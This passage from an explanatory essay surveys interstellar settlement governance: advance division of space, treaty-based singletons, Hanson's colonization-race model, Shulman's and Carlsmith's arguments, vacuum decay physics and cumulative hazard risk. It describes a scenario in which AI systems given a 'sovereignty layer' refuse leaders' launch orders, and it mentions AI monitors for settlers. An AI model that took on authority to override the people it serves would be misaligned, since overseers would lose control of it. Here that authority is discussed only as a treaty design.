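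Power stations fit this picture, since cheating on one year's quota brings a modest gain that the other side can soon match. An early launch toward unclaimed stars might be worth far more. If *T* rises from 5 to 100 and the other numbers stay the same, *d* has to be about 0.98, so each side must care about the future almost as much as the present. The first mover's advantage may also be permanent, in which case retaliation can't restore the balance.

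In *Space governance*, the career advice organization 80,000 Hours is also doubtful about delay. Companies want to protect a growing industry and governments worry about rivals dominating space, so a serious delay may require more multilateral agreement than is likely. The organization sees more promise in deciding now how to settle property disputes, or how to allocate property in advance, and how to restrict weapons.

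### Dividing the universe in advance

Powers have divided unknown territory before. *Carving up the future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how Spain and Portugal agreed on a line between their claims within 15 months of Columbus's return in March 1493. They had no maps and did not agree that he had found a new continent. Brazilians speak Portuguese today because of where the line fell. The agreement worked tolerably well between the two signatories but did much less to restrain England, France and the Netherlands, which all founded colonies on the Spanish side.

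The space governance supplement to *AI 2040* gives the most developed modern version of such an agreement. In it, delegates negotiate a treaty that sets some universal rights and distributes claims to cosmic resources widely. Holders may then sell their claims. The supplement suggests a possible waiting period before sales, but calls it somewhat paternalistic. In the scenario's epilogue, one plan would give 10% of resources to people who had behaved altruistically.

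There are two good arguments for settling shares early. First, according to the supplement, if people expect to divide the universe by bargaining power, they will spend the intelligence explosion competing for position instead of reducing its risks. Second, there is enough for everyone to have a great deal. About 20 billion galaxies the size of the Milky Way may be within reach, so an equal split among 8 billion people would give each person two or three.

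In July 2026, *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objected that the division would not stay equal, because people who were rich when advanced AI arrived would buy up the claims of those who weren't, and the resulting inequality would last forever. Its example is the privatization of Soviet industry, when ordinary Russians received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and control passed to a few people within a decade.

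The essay argues that this kind of inequality is worse than inequality in luxuries. A second mansion adds little to a rich person's life. But a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and in the far future more usable energy would mean a longer life. Someone with a single galaxy would die about a thousand times sooner than someone with a thousand. This argument depends on extra years keeping their value, and the trillionth year of life may not matter as much as the fiftieth. The essay has a stronger case when it argues that nobody should have to die early because of how wealth happened to be distributed in one decade.

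It offers two remedies. The first is to make shares inalienable, so that no one could sell them, use them as collateral or lease them for a thousand years, much as the law already forbids people to sell their organs or sign over their Social Security benefits. The second is to allocate only the nearest 1,000 light-years now and let future generations decide about each more distant shell. That first sphere contains on the order of 10 million stars, or one for every 800 people, so nearly all stars would remain unallocated.

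Readers criticized both the scheme and the remedies. If each person gets a share, people could copy themselves to collect more, so the essay's author suggests counting all of a person's copies as one person. Another reader thinks that property is power, and that great inequality would grow worse as the rich used their holdings to take more. In *On owning galaxies*, Simon Lermen rejects the assumption that property rights would survive superintelligence, and argues that it shows a lack of imagination.

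The remedies would also require more enforcement than the original scheme. A market in galaxies requires somebody to stop theft, which is the nightwatchman's job in the supplement. If shares are inalienable, somebody must also detect disguised sales, perhaps between parties in different star systems. Keeping distant shells closed would require enforcement for thousands of years.

Dividing space among governments instead of individuals would reduce the need for a common enforcer, but each government would then rule its share as it liked. A dictatorship's share might hold far more people than have ever lived on Earth. People who worry about suffering in territories too well defended for outsiders to intervene would have little reason to sign such an agreement.

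### When an agreement becomes a singleton

An agreement can meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton only if it could stop its strongest member, or several members acting together, from breaking it once they had decided to.

Monitoring alone is not enough to enforce an agreement. In the early 1990s, professional inspectors under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty caught North Korea giving a false account of its nuclear material. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had done their job, but the other parties were unwilling to do what was needed to stop North Korea.

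Adding a power to use force may not be enough either. The UN Security Council can authorize war against a state that threatens the peace, but each of its five permanent members can veto a decision against itself. The Council can therefore govern weak states much as a singleton would, but not the strong ones, which are the most likely to launch interstellar probes.

If three powers held 40%, 35% and 25% of the world's military strength and promised to act together against any of them that launched without permission, the two smaller ones could stop the largest, 60 to 40, as long as both kept their promise. If each had a 90% chance of doing so, independently of the other, both would do so 81% of the time. The strongest power might gamble on the other 19%. The two largest could also break the agreement together, and the third would be unable to stop them. If the shares were 55%, 25% and 20%,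 the two smaller powers could not stop the strongest even if both kept their promise.

The agreement gets closer to a singleton as its members' response becomes more certain. They might put their forces under a common command, or build machines that respond automatically. *AI 2040* describes a scenario of this kind on Earth. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who worked on the scenario, the United States and China begin with a deal that each can verify without trusting the other. They send inspectors to chip factories, trace an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centers that both sides can audit.

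The planners don't expect such a deal to last. The essay cites New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026, and a nuclear agreement with Iran that barely survived two years. Hidden chips might also let a government that cheated catch up after a decade or so. In the scenario, the two governments therefore use the time the deal gives them to develop AI they can trust, and around 2040 they hand it the "sovereignty layer" of government. Presidents and party leaders still make policy, but if one of them tries to launch the missiles without cause, the AI refuses.

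From then on the arrangement closely resembles a singleton, although it began as a treaty between rivals and both governments still exist. Its AI systems may come from different countries and bargain with one another, but together they would form the highest authority if no government could overrule them and they could be relied on to settle their differences peacefully. If they might still fight over a disputed galaxy, they would be rival powers, as the governments were before them.

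A singleton that grew out of a treaty could be better than one that grew out of conquest. Its members could write limits into the treaty, give each member a share of control, and require the singleton to lapse unless they renewed it. These safeguards protect the members as a group, but a majority that controlled the common forces could rewrite the limits, and a member that objected could not leave. Small powers may therefore prefer a weaker agreement that they could leave, even though anyone who wanted to launch a probe could leave too.

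## Whether an uncontrolled race would waste the resources of space

If any power can leave an agreement and launch, its rivals have a reason to launch first. Even a peaceful race could do harm, because each side, trying to arrive first, might use up the resources it was racing for. Bostrom took his fear of a colonization race from Robin Hanson's model of one, which is still the starting point for the argument about waste.

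### Seeds and oases

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) pictures space as a desert with scattered "oases", such as stars. A craft he calls a seed lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which sends out more seeds. He assumes that technology has stopped improving, that colonists want different things and nobody controls them, and that an empty oasis goes to whoever lands first. He can't see how anyone could enforce property rights against seeds moving at a large fraction of the speed of light.

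A colony has to decide how long to stay before launching, and how fast, how sturdy and how far-flying to make its seeds. Waiting lets it build more of them but costs time. Longer flights mean fewer stops, but more seeds break down or hit dust on the way. Hanson combines these choices in one ratio:

*G* = *R*(*s*) / (*C* × *A*)

Here *R*(*s*) is the amount of resources a colony has available after *s* years, *C* is the amount needed for one seed, and *A* is the number of seeds the colony must send for one to survive the trip. *G* is therefore the number of surviving offspring a colony can expect. If each generation covers a distance *x* and takes *T* years from landing to landing, the colony's descendants advance at *x*/*T*. The colonists at the frontier will be those with the highest *x*/*T* that still keeps *G* at 1 or more.

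If frontier colonies average two surviving offspring, some of their descendants could launch a little earlier or aim a little farther, lose some offspring as a result, and still not die out. They would pull ahead and become the new frontier, and others could then overtake them in the same way. This selection stops only when *G* has fallen to 1, so that on average one of the seeds a colony launches survives. It can happen even if nobody wants it, because colonists who prefer to slow down and enjoy their star are no longer at the frontier.

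The best schedule satisfies *s* × *g* = *x* × *a*, where *g* is the colony's growth rate when it launches and *a* is the fraction of seeds lost per light-year. The speed of the frontier, *w*, then follows from the speed of the seeds, *v*:

1/*w* = 1/*v* + *a*/*g*

For example, suppose seeds fly at 90% of the speed of light, 1% of them fail per light-year, and the colony launches when its growth has slowed to 5% a year. If the seeds fly 500 light-years, the colony stays 100 years before launching about 150 to get one survivor, and the frontier moves at 76% of light speed. Making the seeds sturdy enough to halve the failure rate would cut the number needed from about 150 to 12, so the colony would spend up to 12 times as many resources on each one.

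Colonists would put this many resources into speed only if they lacked property rights. If they could reserve an oasis, it would still be available when a slow seed that used fewer resources arrived. In a mailing-list discussion of the paper, the cryptographer Wei Dai suggested that other colonists in the area could enforce such rights. Hanson replied that the resources needed to catch "sooners" who slipped ahead, a term for settlers who entered Oklahoma before the land legally opened, would grow roughly exponentially with their lead, since the frontier already moves as fast as anyone can sustain. Dai (1998) then proposed that pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between regions whose colonists share an ancestry, leaving the interiors fairly untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said that someone would have to work out a model to see.

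### What the fire leaves

Most colonists would live behind the frontier, because bad luck makes nearly every lineage fall back eventually. Hanson finds that later generations stay longer at each oasis and settle for worse ones as the good ones fill up. If they keep their ancestors' preferences, they are still in a hurry to catch up and have no patience for projects such as capturing most of a star's light unless the returns come quickly.

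He therefore expects a long-settled region to look nearly empty. It would lack whatever resources support fast growth, and might contain abandoned mines, wrecked seeds and a few oases that everyone missed. Far away there would be a "wall" of busy new colonies. He thought a wave of aliens might already have passed through our part of the galaxy and left it looking as it does.

In "Burning the Cosmic Commons," Hanson compares the race to a wildfire that burns the "easy kindling" and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly alone, though the title suggests that colonists burn everything. He doesn't estimate what fraction of all resources would be used up, and it could be tiny. A colony that captured all the light of a Sun-like star for 1,000 years before launching would use one ten-millionth of the light the star gives off in 10 billion years, and the star would keep shining for anyone who came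 later.

Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) describes a less bleak aftermath. A colony loses very little in the race if it diverts a small share of its resources to people who stay put. A few such people at rare oases could resettle their neighborhood and make the regions behind the frontier "lively and full". Hanson assumes that even moderately developed oases can repel invaders with few resources, so whoever stays first would keep the place. The residents' values would depend on fairly arbitrary habits of their frontier ancestors. Cooperation might also survive in "threads", groups of related colonies that keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis, much as Dai had suggested.

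According to the chapter, a home system that is growing or inventing quickly can overrun a rogue expedition with later, richer and more advanced ships. Once growth slows, reprisals get harder, and fast colonists far enough away can ignore threats and rewards from home. This is a problem for a singleton that hopes to decide late, because the 1998 model implies that the colonists favored by selection would also wait until growth slows before leaving in earnest.

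Hanson put at least a 5% chance on his assumptions applying well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. He also assumes that no seed can reliably fly a million light-years in one voyage, so expansion takes many short hops, and selection acts at each one.

### The price of speed

Hanson represents the resources needed for speed as an abstract function, but the energy can be calculated. A probe of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has a kinetic energy of (γ − 1)*mc*², where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²) and *mc*² is the energy released by converting the probe's whole mass, about 21 megatons of TNT per kilogram. Sandberg (2018) points out in *Space races* that stopping takes more energy. Even a perfect rocket, which turns all its fuel into light, has to carry its braking fuel, and that fuel must be accelerated too.

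The table gives energy as the mass, in kilograms, that would yield it if converted entirely. Delays are measured from the arrival of a light signal sent at the same moment, ignoring the expansion of the universe.

| Speed (fraction of light speed) | Energy per kg of probe | Launch energy per kg of payload, with braking fuel | Delay over 100 light-years | Delay over a billion light-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
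| 0.9 | 1.3 kg | 5.6 kg | 11 years | 111 million years |
| 0.99 | 6.1 kg | 86 kg | 1 year | 10 million years |
| 0.999 | 21.4 kg | 955 kg | 37 days | 1 million years |

Each increase in speed saves less time than the one before. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 of the speed of light saves 101 million years over a billion light-years. Going on to 0.999 saves another 9 million years and takes about 11 times as much extra energy. A civilization with no rivals would have little reason to use that energy.

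In a race, only the order of arrival matters. Over a billion light-years, a probe at 0.9901 of light speed beats one at 0.99 by about 100,000 years, so each side has a reason to go slightly faster than the other. The value of what they are racing for wouldn't limit this escalation. A star like the Sun contains 2 × 10^30 kilograms of matter, so winning one would justify using almost any amount of resources on a single probe.

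Near the speed of light, the thin gas between the stars strikes a probe like a particle beam. *Analytical Scaling of Relativistic Drag in the Interstellar Medium* (2026) finds that the gas hardly slows a large probe, but that heating of the front surface limits its speed. According to Sandberg, a one-meter cube would reach the melting point of iron at γ of about 12, or 99.7% of light speed. A thin meter-long rod could reach γ of 96, or about 99.995%.

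*Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers much faster vessels, 100 meters across with γ around 10,000. Overcoming drag in a dense gas cloud would take about 10^18 watts, a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. But the power per unit area at the front of the vessel would be about two million times that at the Sun's surface, and a hull that absorbed even a small part of it would not last.

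A limit on speed also limits the energy needed to send each kilogram. At γ of 96, sending one kilogram of payload with its braking fuel takes the energy in about 18 tonnes of matter. Sandberg uses 10 billion as a rough number of stars in the galaxy, and the largest payload he mentions is 500 tons. Sending that much to every star at this speed would use about 9 × 10^19 kilograms, roughly a tenth of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid. These figures assume an ideal rocket, and real engines would be far less efficient. A fusion rocket would need over 200,000 kilograms at launch for each kilogram of payload to brake from 0.9 of light speed, although a magnetic sail that drags against the gas might replace most of that fuel. The galaxy has enough matter to allow for a lot of inefficiency.

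Dust could increase the resources required by destroying probes. Sandberg finds that the number of spares needed tends toward extremes. Either the route is safe enough for a few probes to suffice, or it is so dangerous that the sender has to launch as many tiny probes as possible.

He concludes that his analysis doesn't support the view that large-scale settlement will waste significant resources. Much of the disagreement with Hanson is about how many hops settlement takes. An earlier paper by Armstrong and Sandberg describes a civilization using a small part of one solar system to send probes directly to every reachable galaxy. Then only the home system supplies resources for the long voyages, and selection acts over few generations. If instead each of 10 billion colonies burned its own star system to reach the next, they would use up the galaxy.

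By Sandberg's own calculations, racers have some reason to stop along the way. In one example, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources flies 200 light-years at 0.83 of light speed and arrives after 240 years. A poorer group can reach only 0.55 of light speed, but if it first spends 7 to 40 years spreading through nearby space and gathering matter, it can arrive sooner, in as little as 214 years. The richer group could have won by doing the same, so if both raced well, both would harvest their neighborhoods. This harvesting need not use up much. Even a γ of around 100 million requires harvesting a region only 464 times wider than a γ of 2 does, and heat rules out a γ anywhere near that high.

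He also warns that settlers could still waste a great deal if they leave without good rules. Most of the value of matter and energy may lie in the distant future, when the universe will be colder and computation will take far less energy. He cites an estimate that using resources too early could lose a factor of 10^30. A race could therefore be ruinous even if travel used few resources, if it led people to use up what they had before someone else took it.

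### The Eudaimonians and the Locusts

Carl Shulman, who writes about humanity's long-term future, answered Hanson in 2012 with a story about two civilizations that start close together at about the same time in an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Locusts seem bound to win, since the Eudaimonians have to stop to make people happy.

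Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians would be almost as competitive as the Locusts, because they could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the farthest accessible galaxies, and only then use their stars to support good lives. Their probes would need to carry instructions for what to do after the race, but a self-replicating probe already carries an AI, star maps and a vast engineering library, so the instructions might add a billionth to its data and slow it by a trillionth. When the Locusts had gone 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be one hundredth of a light-year, or about four days, behind, which is much less than the ordinary variation in the distances between stars.

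The result depends on the race being finite. The cosmological horizon is only some billions of light-years away, so the race ends before the handicap matters. In an endless universe, even a handicap of one part in a trillion would eventually let the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians and take everything beyond them.

The Eudaimonians also have to remain Eudaimonians for billions of years. Shulman expects error-correcting codes to protect a probe's goals much better than biology protects genes. When a reader objected that the plan takes a lot of foresight and self-control, Shulman replied that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding it in a human. That seems right for machines that stay as their makers built them, but it is less obvious for human settlers or for an AI that keeps redesigning itself.

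In Shulman's account, the Eudaimonians would burn resources for speed early on, like everyone else, because a slightly faster start can then win a great many later colonies. But the gain from burning shrinks as the universe fills up, and colonists who want somewhere to live have no reason to burn the last oases. Locusts left behind might still dismantle whole solar systems for a one-in-10-trillion chance of reaching the frontier.

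On this view, the loss comes from who owns the resources rather than from waste. Shulman says that if the two civilizations split the universe evenly and the Eudaimonians wasted nothing, the result could still be only half as good as if the Eudaimonians owned all of it. A singleton that let Locusts leave could therefore lose half the value of the future even if colonizing quickly used few resources.

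### Racers who would rather not race

In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two problems that Hanson's image combines (Carlsmith 2025, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*). The first is a race that every participant would like to slow down. Coordination can fix this, at least in principle, because no participant wants the waste. The second is locusts, which might burn a galaxy to travel 1% faster to the next one. They would turn down an offer to stop, because they want to burn it. Even an AI that cared only about making paperclips would accept that offer, since it wants the galaxy for paperclips.

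So agreements among powers might deal with ordinary racing but would do nothing about Locusts. Carlsmith argues that someone must keep such agents from arising or growing strong, perhaps by banning their creation or limiting settlement. He finds this frightening but still thinks the best futures require a good deal of it. A ban would also have to cover agents that are only partly Locust-like. He expects steady pressure toward Locust-like values, because agents that come to value power for its own sake may outcompete those that want it for something else.

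He is less sure that a Locust universe would be worthless than Shulman's story suggests. Mainly out of fairness to the Locusts, he adds that they would probably be very intelligent, since they have to build spaceships, and that consciousness may come with that intelligence.

Carlsmith says he is not an expert on the physics of settlement, and the scenario of burning a galaxy for a 1% gain looks unlikely given the numbers above. Raising a probe from 98% to 99% of light speed would get it to Andromeda about 26,000 years sooner and use an extra 46 kilograms of matter per kilogram of payload. To burn a galaxy that way, the Locusts would have to launch a large fraction of a galaxy.

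### Buying numbers instead of speed

Wei Dai returned to the subject in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* (2026). He disputes the assumption that agents with good values can keep their share of resources by copying whatever their rivals do. He argues that copying works only if one side's gain is always the other's loss, and that a wasteful space race leaves less for everybody.

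The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that a very small part of the available resources would be enough to send an absurd number of probes at nearly top speed, so burning more wouldn't help. He added that he hadn't looked into it seriously. Dai posted an AI-generated argument that racers would have to convert almost all their matter into propulsion, because the energy needed rises without limit near the speed of light. The physics is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because at some point more speed gives no further advantage. Dai agreed that the argument wasn't conclusive and argued instead that a racer who can't usefully go faster can still send more colony ships, and warships to escort them.

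He gave a small model. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each player's share of the second galaxy equals its share of the total spending on the contest, so a player that spends *a* while its rival spends *b* ends up with

(0.5 − *a*) + *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Once each side spends 0.25 of a galaxy, half of what it owns, neither can improve its position. They split the second galaxy and finish with 0.75 each. Had they agreed to split it without a contest, they would have 1 each, so the contest wastes a quarter of their combined resources.

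The loss grows with the number of rivals. If *n* equal players compete on these terms for a prize, and each has enough resources to fight for it, together they spend (*n* − 1)/*n* of its value. Two players spend half its value and ten spend 90%.

Whether a race would waste resources depends on whether using more of them wins a larger share of space. Sandberg allows one case where it might. When rivals have hit the speed limit, sending extra probes improves a side's chance of arriving first, since either side's lead probe may hit something on the way. But this matters only when the rivals are nearly tied. A head start of one year, or a base a few light-years closer, would decide most stars regardless of extra probes. Two powers launching from the same solar system in the same month could tie, so this is chiefly a problem for rivals on Earth. Even they would stop gaining from extra probes once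 each was sure that one of its own would survive, unless the probes had to fight for the star on arrival.

Another participant in the exchange had once thought Hanson was probably right. After studying the question, this person put the chance that uncoordinated settlement would waste most of the galaxy's resources at about 30%, and thought nobody had a strong argument either way. That estimate may be a little high if racing means only competing on speed, because heat seems to limit the resources spent that way, but it is reasonable if racing includes fighting.

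### What would settle it

How much a race would waste depends partly on how much of a star's energy colonists could turn into speed while the race lasts. The Sun will convert only about 0.07% of its mass into light over its whole life, so colonists who had to rely on starlight could waste little of a star before moving on. Dai suggests that they might feed matter into small black holes and collect the radiation, which could quickly convert nearly all of the matter into energy. Sandberg also assumes that mature civilizations can turn mass freely into energy. With such technology, Locusts could use up a star during the race and leave nothing for patient settlers who arrived later.

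The waste also depends on whether later arrivals can displace earlier ones. If they can't, each contest ends once the first probe is entrenched, and the speed of light caps the expense. If they can, owners have to keep arming against everyone within reach, and no comparable limit caps spending on weapons. The contest Dai describes would then repeat at every star for as long as anyone had something to take. A nightwatchman's rule against launching too fast wouldn't prevent this spending, which would come after the probes had landed.

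## Whether one settlement could destroy all the others

Contests over stars could waste a great deal, but most of the damage would stay near the fighting. Damage from universe-scale hazards would spread far beyond its source, and the one physicists have studied most closely is vacuum decay.

### How empty space could decay

In quantum field theory, fields fill all of space, and particles are ripples in those fields. A vacuum is a state in which the fields have less energy than in any nearby state. One of them, the Higgs field, has the same nonzero strength everywhere, and particles such as electrons get their mass from it. A much stronger Higgs field would have more energy than today's, but an even stronger one might have less. Our vacuum would then be metastable, like a mountain lake that a ridge keeps from running down to the sea.

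Quantum mechanics lets a small region tunnel through the ridge and form a bubble of the lower-energy vacuum. The inside of the bubble releases energy in proportion to its volume, while the wall costs energy in proportion to its area. If ε is the energy released per unit of volume, σ is the cost per unit of wall, and *R* is the radius, the bubble's total energy is

*E* = 4π*R*²σ − (4/3)π*R*³ε

A bubble with a radius below 2σ/ε needs energy to grow, so it shrinks and vanishes. A larger one releases energy as it grows, and its wall soon approaches the speed of light. A bubble that forms spontaneously gets no outside energy, so it has to appear at the radius where its total energy *E* is zero. *Spacetime and vacuum as seen from Moscow* gives this critical radius as 3σ/ε. Someone trying to cause decay could instead supply enough energy to push a bubble past 2σ/ε.

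In 1980 the physicists Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia worked out how gravity affects vacuum decay, in a paper that *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* lists as the classic on the subject. They found that if the new vacuum has negative energy, as a lower state of the Higgs field would, the space inside the bubble collapses. Nothing could live there for long, even if some new chemistry were possible. People outside would get almost no warning, because the wall would arrive just behind the light from the bubble's formation.

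### How close our vacuum is to the boundary

When the Higgs field is very strong, its energy is roughly λ*h*⁴/4, where *h* is the field's strength and λ is a number that changes slowly with *h*. The top quark, the heaviest known particle, pushes λ downward as *h* grows. According to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026), λ falls below zero when *h* reaches about 10^10 GeV, nearly a million times the energy of collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. If the formula still holds at that strength, our vacuum is metastable.

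Spontaneous vacuum decay is nothing to worry about. Bednyakov, Fedoruk and Kazakov (2025), in *On the renormalization-group analysis of the SM*, place our universe close to the boundary between stable and metastable, but far from the region where decay would probably have happened already. *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability* (2024) corrects one part of the decay rate by 6%, which slightly shortens the vacuum's expected lifetime but leaves it much longer than the age of the universe.

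Whether our vacuum is stable depends mostly on two measurements, the strength of the strong nuclear force and the mass of the top quark. In *Vacuum Stability in the Standard Model and Beyond*, Hiller, Höhne and colleagues (2024) calculated how far each measured quantity would have to move, with the others fixed, to make the vacuum stable. The Higgs mass would have to move 24 standard deviations, so an error in measuring it can't plausibly be large enough. The strength of the strong force would have to move 3.7. The top quark's mass, when physicists work it out from how often collisions produce top quarks, would have to move only 1.9, from 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV to 171.1 GeV.

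A more precise method gives 172.57 ± 0.29 GeV for the top mass, which would put stability 5.1 standard deviations away. But that method relies on computer simulations of collisions, and the mass it gives is not exactly the one needed for the stability calculation. The 2026 review of top-quark physics puts the upper limit for stability at 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV. Two recent values for the appropriate mass, 172.1 ± 0.6 and 170.5 ± 0.8 GeV, agree with the limit to within about one standard deviation. A third, 172.81 ± 0.26 GeV, is about 2.6 standard deviations above it. The evidence leans toward metastability, but *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) concludes that physicists can't yet rule out a stable vacuum.

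All these estimates assume that the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, holds up to energies around 10^19 GeV, and few physicists expect it to. Undiscovered particles that interact with the Higgs field could make the vacuum stable, and Hiller and colleagues found that many kinds would do so without contradicting existing experiments.

Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked 105 physicists how likely it is that our vacuum is metastable. The 20 who answered gave an average of 45.6%, but their answers fell into three groups. Seven gave 70% to 95%, because the Standard Model predicts metastability. Seven gave 10% or less, mostly because they distrust the Standard Model at the energies involved. The other six chose 50%, often to mean that nobody can know.

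### What cosmic rays have already tested

In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees asked whether a particle accelerator could set off vacuum decay. They looked at cosmic rays, fast particles from space that collide with one another and with other matter. According to *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, they found that about 10^47 collisions comparable to those at RHIC, an American collider, had happened in the part of the past that could have affected us. RHIC planned about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years, so about 5 × 10^35 times as many had already happened naturally without vacuum decay destroying us. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) uses the same reasoning for the Large Hadron Collider.

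Our survival alone doesn't show that decay is rare, because nobody could be around to observe a region where it had happened. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom addressed this problem in 2005 by considering when Earth formed. If such catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a bubble of decay reached them. Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, so they concluded that such catastrophes strike a given place less than about once in a billion years.

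The cosmic-ray argument works well for accelerators like ours but much less well for an advanced settlement, as Strumia (2023) explains in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*. A bubble big enough to grow contains about 1,000 Higgs particles in one tiny region. A collision between two particles almost never produces this, even at very high energy, and Strumia puts the chance at very roughly *e*^−1000 per collision. Even on generous assumptions, fewer than *e*^160 cosmic-ray collisions have reached the relevant energy. Cosmic rays would therefore almost certainly have failed to trigger decay even if our vacuum is metastable. Their failure is poor evidence about what would happen if someone deliberately brought 1,000 Higgs particles together, because 1,000 cosmic rays have never collided at once at such energies.

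The early universe was hot enough to supply the energy for vacuum decay, but heat also raises the energy barrier that the Higgs field has to cross. Strumia argues that decay would have been extremely slow then too. This weakens the objection, made by four physicists in the survey, that anything technology could trigger would have happened naturally by now.

Strumia doesn't think anyone could do it soon. He calls the machines he considers unrealistic, and says that ordinary particles produced alongside the Higgs particles would tend to heat the region and stabilize it. But the total energy needed is small by everyday standards, and the hard part is concentrating it, whereas Stone's idea of capping each settlement's resources assumes that a hazard needs something like a star's worth of energy. A cap would help here only if the machine that concentrates the energy had to be enormous. It might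 have to be, since the survey's respondents mentioned accelerators as wide as the Sun.

The survey's second question was whether arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger decay if our vacuum is metastable. Eleven of the 20 answered 0%. Five answered 90% or more, reasoning that a determined civilization could eventually do anything physics allows. The published average is 18.8%, which seems to be a mistake, since those five answers and two others of 50% and 10% would bring it to at least 25%. Either figure, combined with the 45.6% for metastability, gives roughly one chance in ten that technology could ever destroy the vacuum. Some physicists declined to take part because they feared headlines about dangerous colliders, and Stone and colleagues suspect the same fear may have lowered some of the answers.

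### Strange matter and hostile machines

Ordinary atomic nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain a third kind, and some physicists have speculated that it might be more stable than ordinary matter and convert whatever it touched. In the worst case, a lump released in one star system would convert planets there and scatter fragments toward other systems. The main reason for doubt is again the cosmic-ray argument. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes that CERN uses this argument in the same form for strange matter as for vacuum decay. Lumps of strange matter would also travel more slowly than light, so distant settlements might have some warning.

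Someone could build a probe that copies itself and attacks any civilization it finds, and doing so would require no new physics. Stone quotes the novelist Charles Stross's warning that "it only has to happen once". But the danger to established settlements depends on whether attackers can beat defenders who have had centuries to prepare. A probe that arrives alone in a settled system is heavily outnumbered. It would be much more dangerous if its builders released it into unsettled space, where it could multiply before anyone noticed.

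### Stone's guesses and Finnveden's reply

Stone's 2025 post lists ten hazards, with his best guesses at the chance that each is possible and the chance that it would end a galactic civilization. Lukas Finnveden, an AI safety researcher, replied item by item. Neither presents these numbers as measurements. The table shows seven of the ten hazards.

| Hazard | Possible? | Would it end a galactic civilization? | Finnveden's reply |
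|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | Advanced societies could probably find and destroy them |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% | Knows little about it |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | 50% is for metastability; triggering decay is less likely, though still a serious worry |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% | 50% seems high |
| Social collapse or loss of values | 10% | 100% | Worrying, but too broad, and need not spread from one place to everywhere |
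| Superintelligence | 100% | 80% | Defense probably beats attack |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% | Defense probably beats attack |

The other three are the decay of subatomic particles, changes to the constants of physics and interference from other universes. Stone gives them a 10% chance of being possible and a 100% chance of being fatal if they are.

If the ten guesses were independent, there would be a 99.6% chance that at least one hazard is both real and fatal. That total is very sensitive to Finnveden's objections. Without social collapse and the three entries that depend on attackers winning, it falls to 71%. Also cutting vacuum decay to 10%, close to what the survey implies, lowers it to 48%. Stone also says that a conservative guess for the exotic physics would be nearer 1% than 10%, which would lower the total to about 14%. Even 14% would justify a lot of caution, but it is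 far from near certainty.

Stone and Finnveden also disagree about what "possible" means. Stone settled on 50% for vacuum decay partly because one of the survey's respondents convinced him that advanced technology can bring about anything physics permits. Finnveden objects that physicists can describe a black hole of 10^100 kilograms, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms. A lower-energy vacuum might likewise be something we can describe but never reach.

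Finnveden doubts that interstellar travel will doom the future. He expects it to be slow and difficult enough that people will have very capable AI first and plenty of time to find solutions, such as sending AI monitors with the settlers. Stone worries that technology could advance much faster than wisdom and that somebody could launch too early.

### How small chances add up

The argument for controlling every settlement doesn't require any one of them to be especially reckless. If each settled system has a chance *p* of triggering a universe-scale hazard in a century, and there are *N* systems, the chance that at least one of them does so is

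1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

When *p* is tiny, this is very close to 1 − *e*^(−*pN*), so the chance depends almost entirely on the product *pN*. Suppose *p* is one in 10^12 and people have settled 10^11 systems, about as many as there are stars in the galaxy. The product is 0.1, which gives a chance of about 10% per century. Over ten centuries the product is 1 and the chance is 63%.

| Chance per system per century | One century | Ten centuries | A million years |
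|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10^12 | 10% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 10^14 | 0.1% | 1% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 10^16 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 10% |

Making each system 100 times safer gives a civilization 100 times as much time. For a civilization to last a billion years with only a 1% chance of disaster, *p* would have to be about one in 10^20.

Replying to Stone, Toby Ord used a simple model to weigh this growing danger against the protection that extra settlements provide. In the model, each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying all of them, and survivors can resettle any lost planet. With *n* planets, the risk of losing them all in a century is then about 0.1^*n* + *n*/1,000,000.

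In Ord's example, the risk of total destruction per century is 10% with one planet and about 1% with two. It is lowest with six planets, at about seven in a million. After that, each new planet adds more danger than protection, and with a million planets the risk reaches 63%. The first few settlements provide nearly all the protection, while the danger grows with every one. Ord picked the numbers arbitrarily, so the example is not a recommendation to settle exactly six planets.

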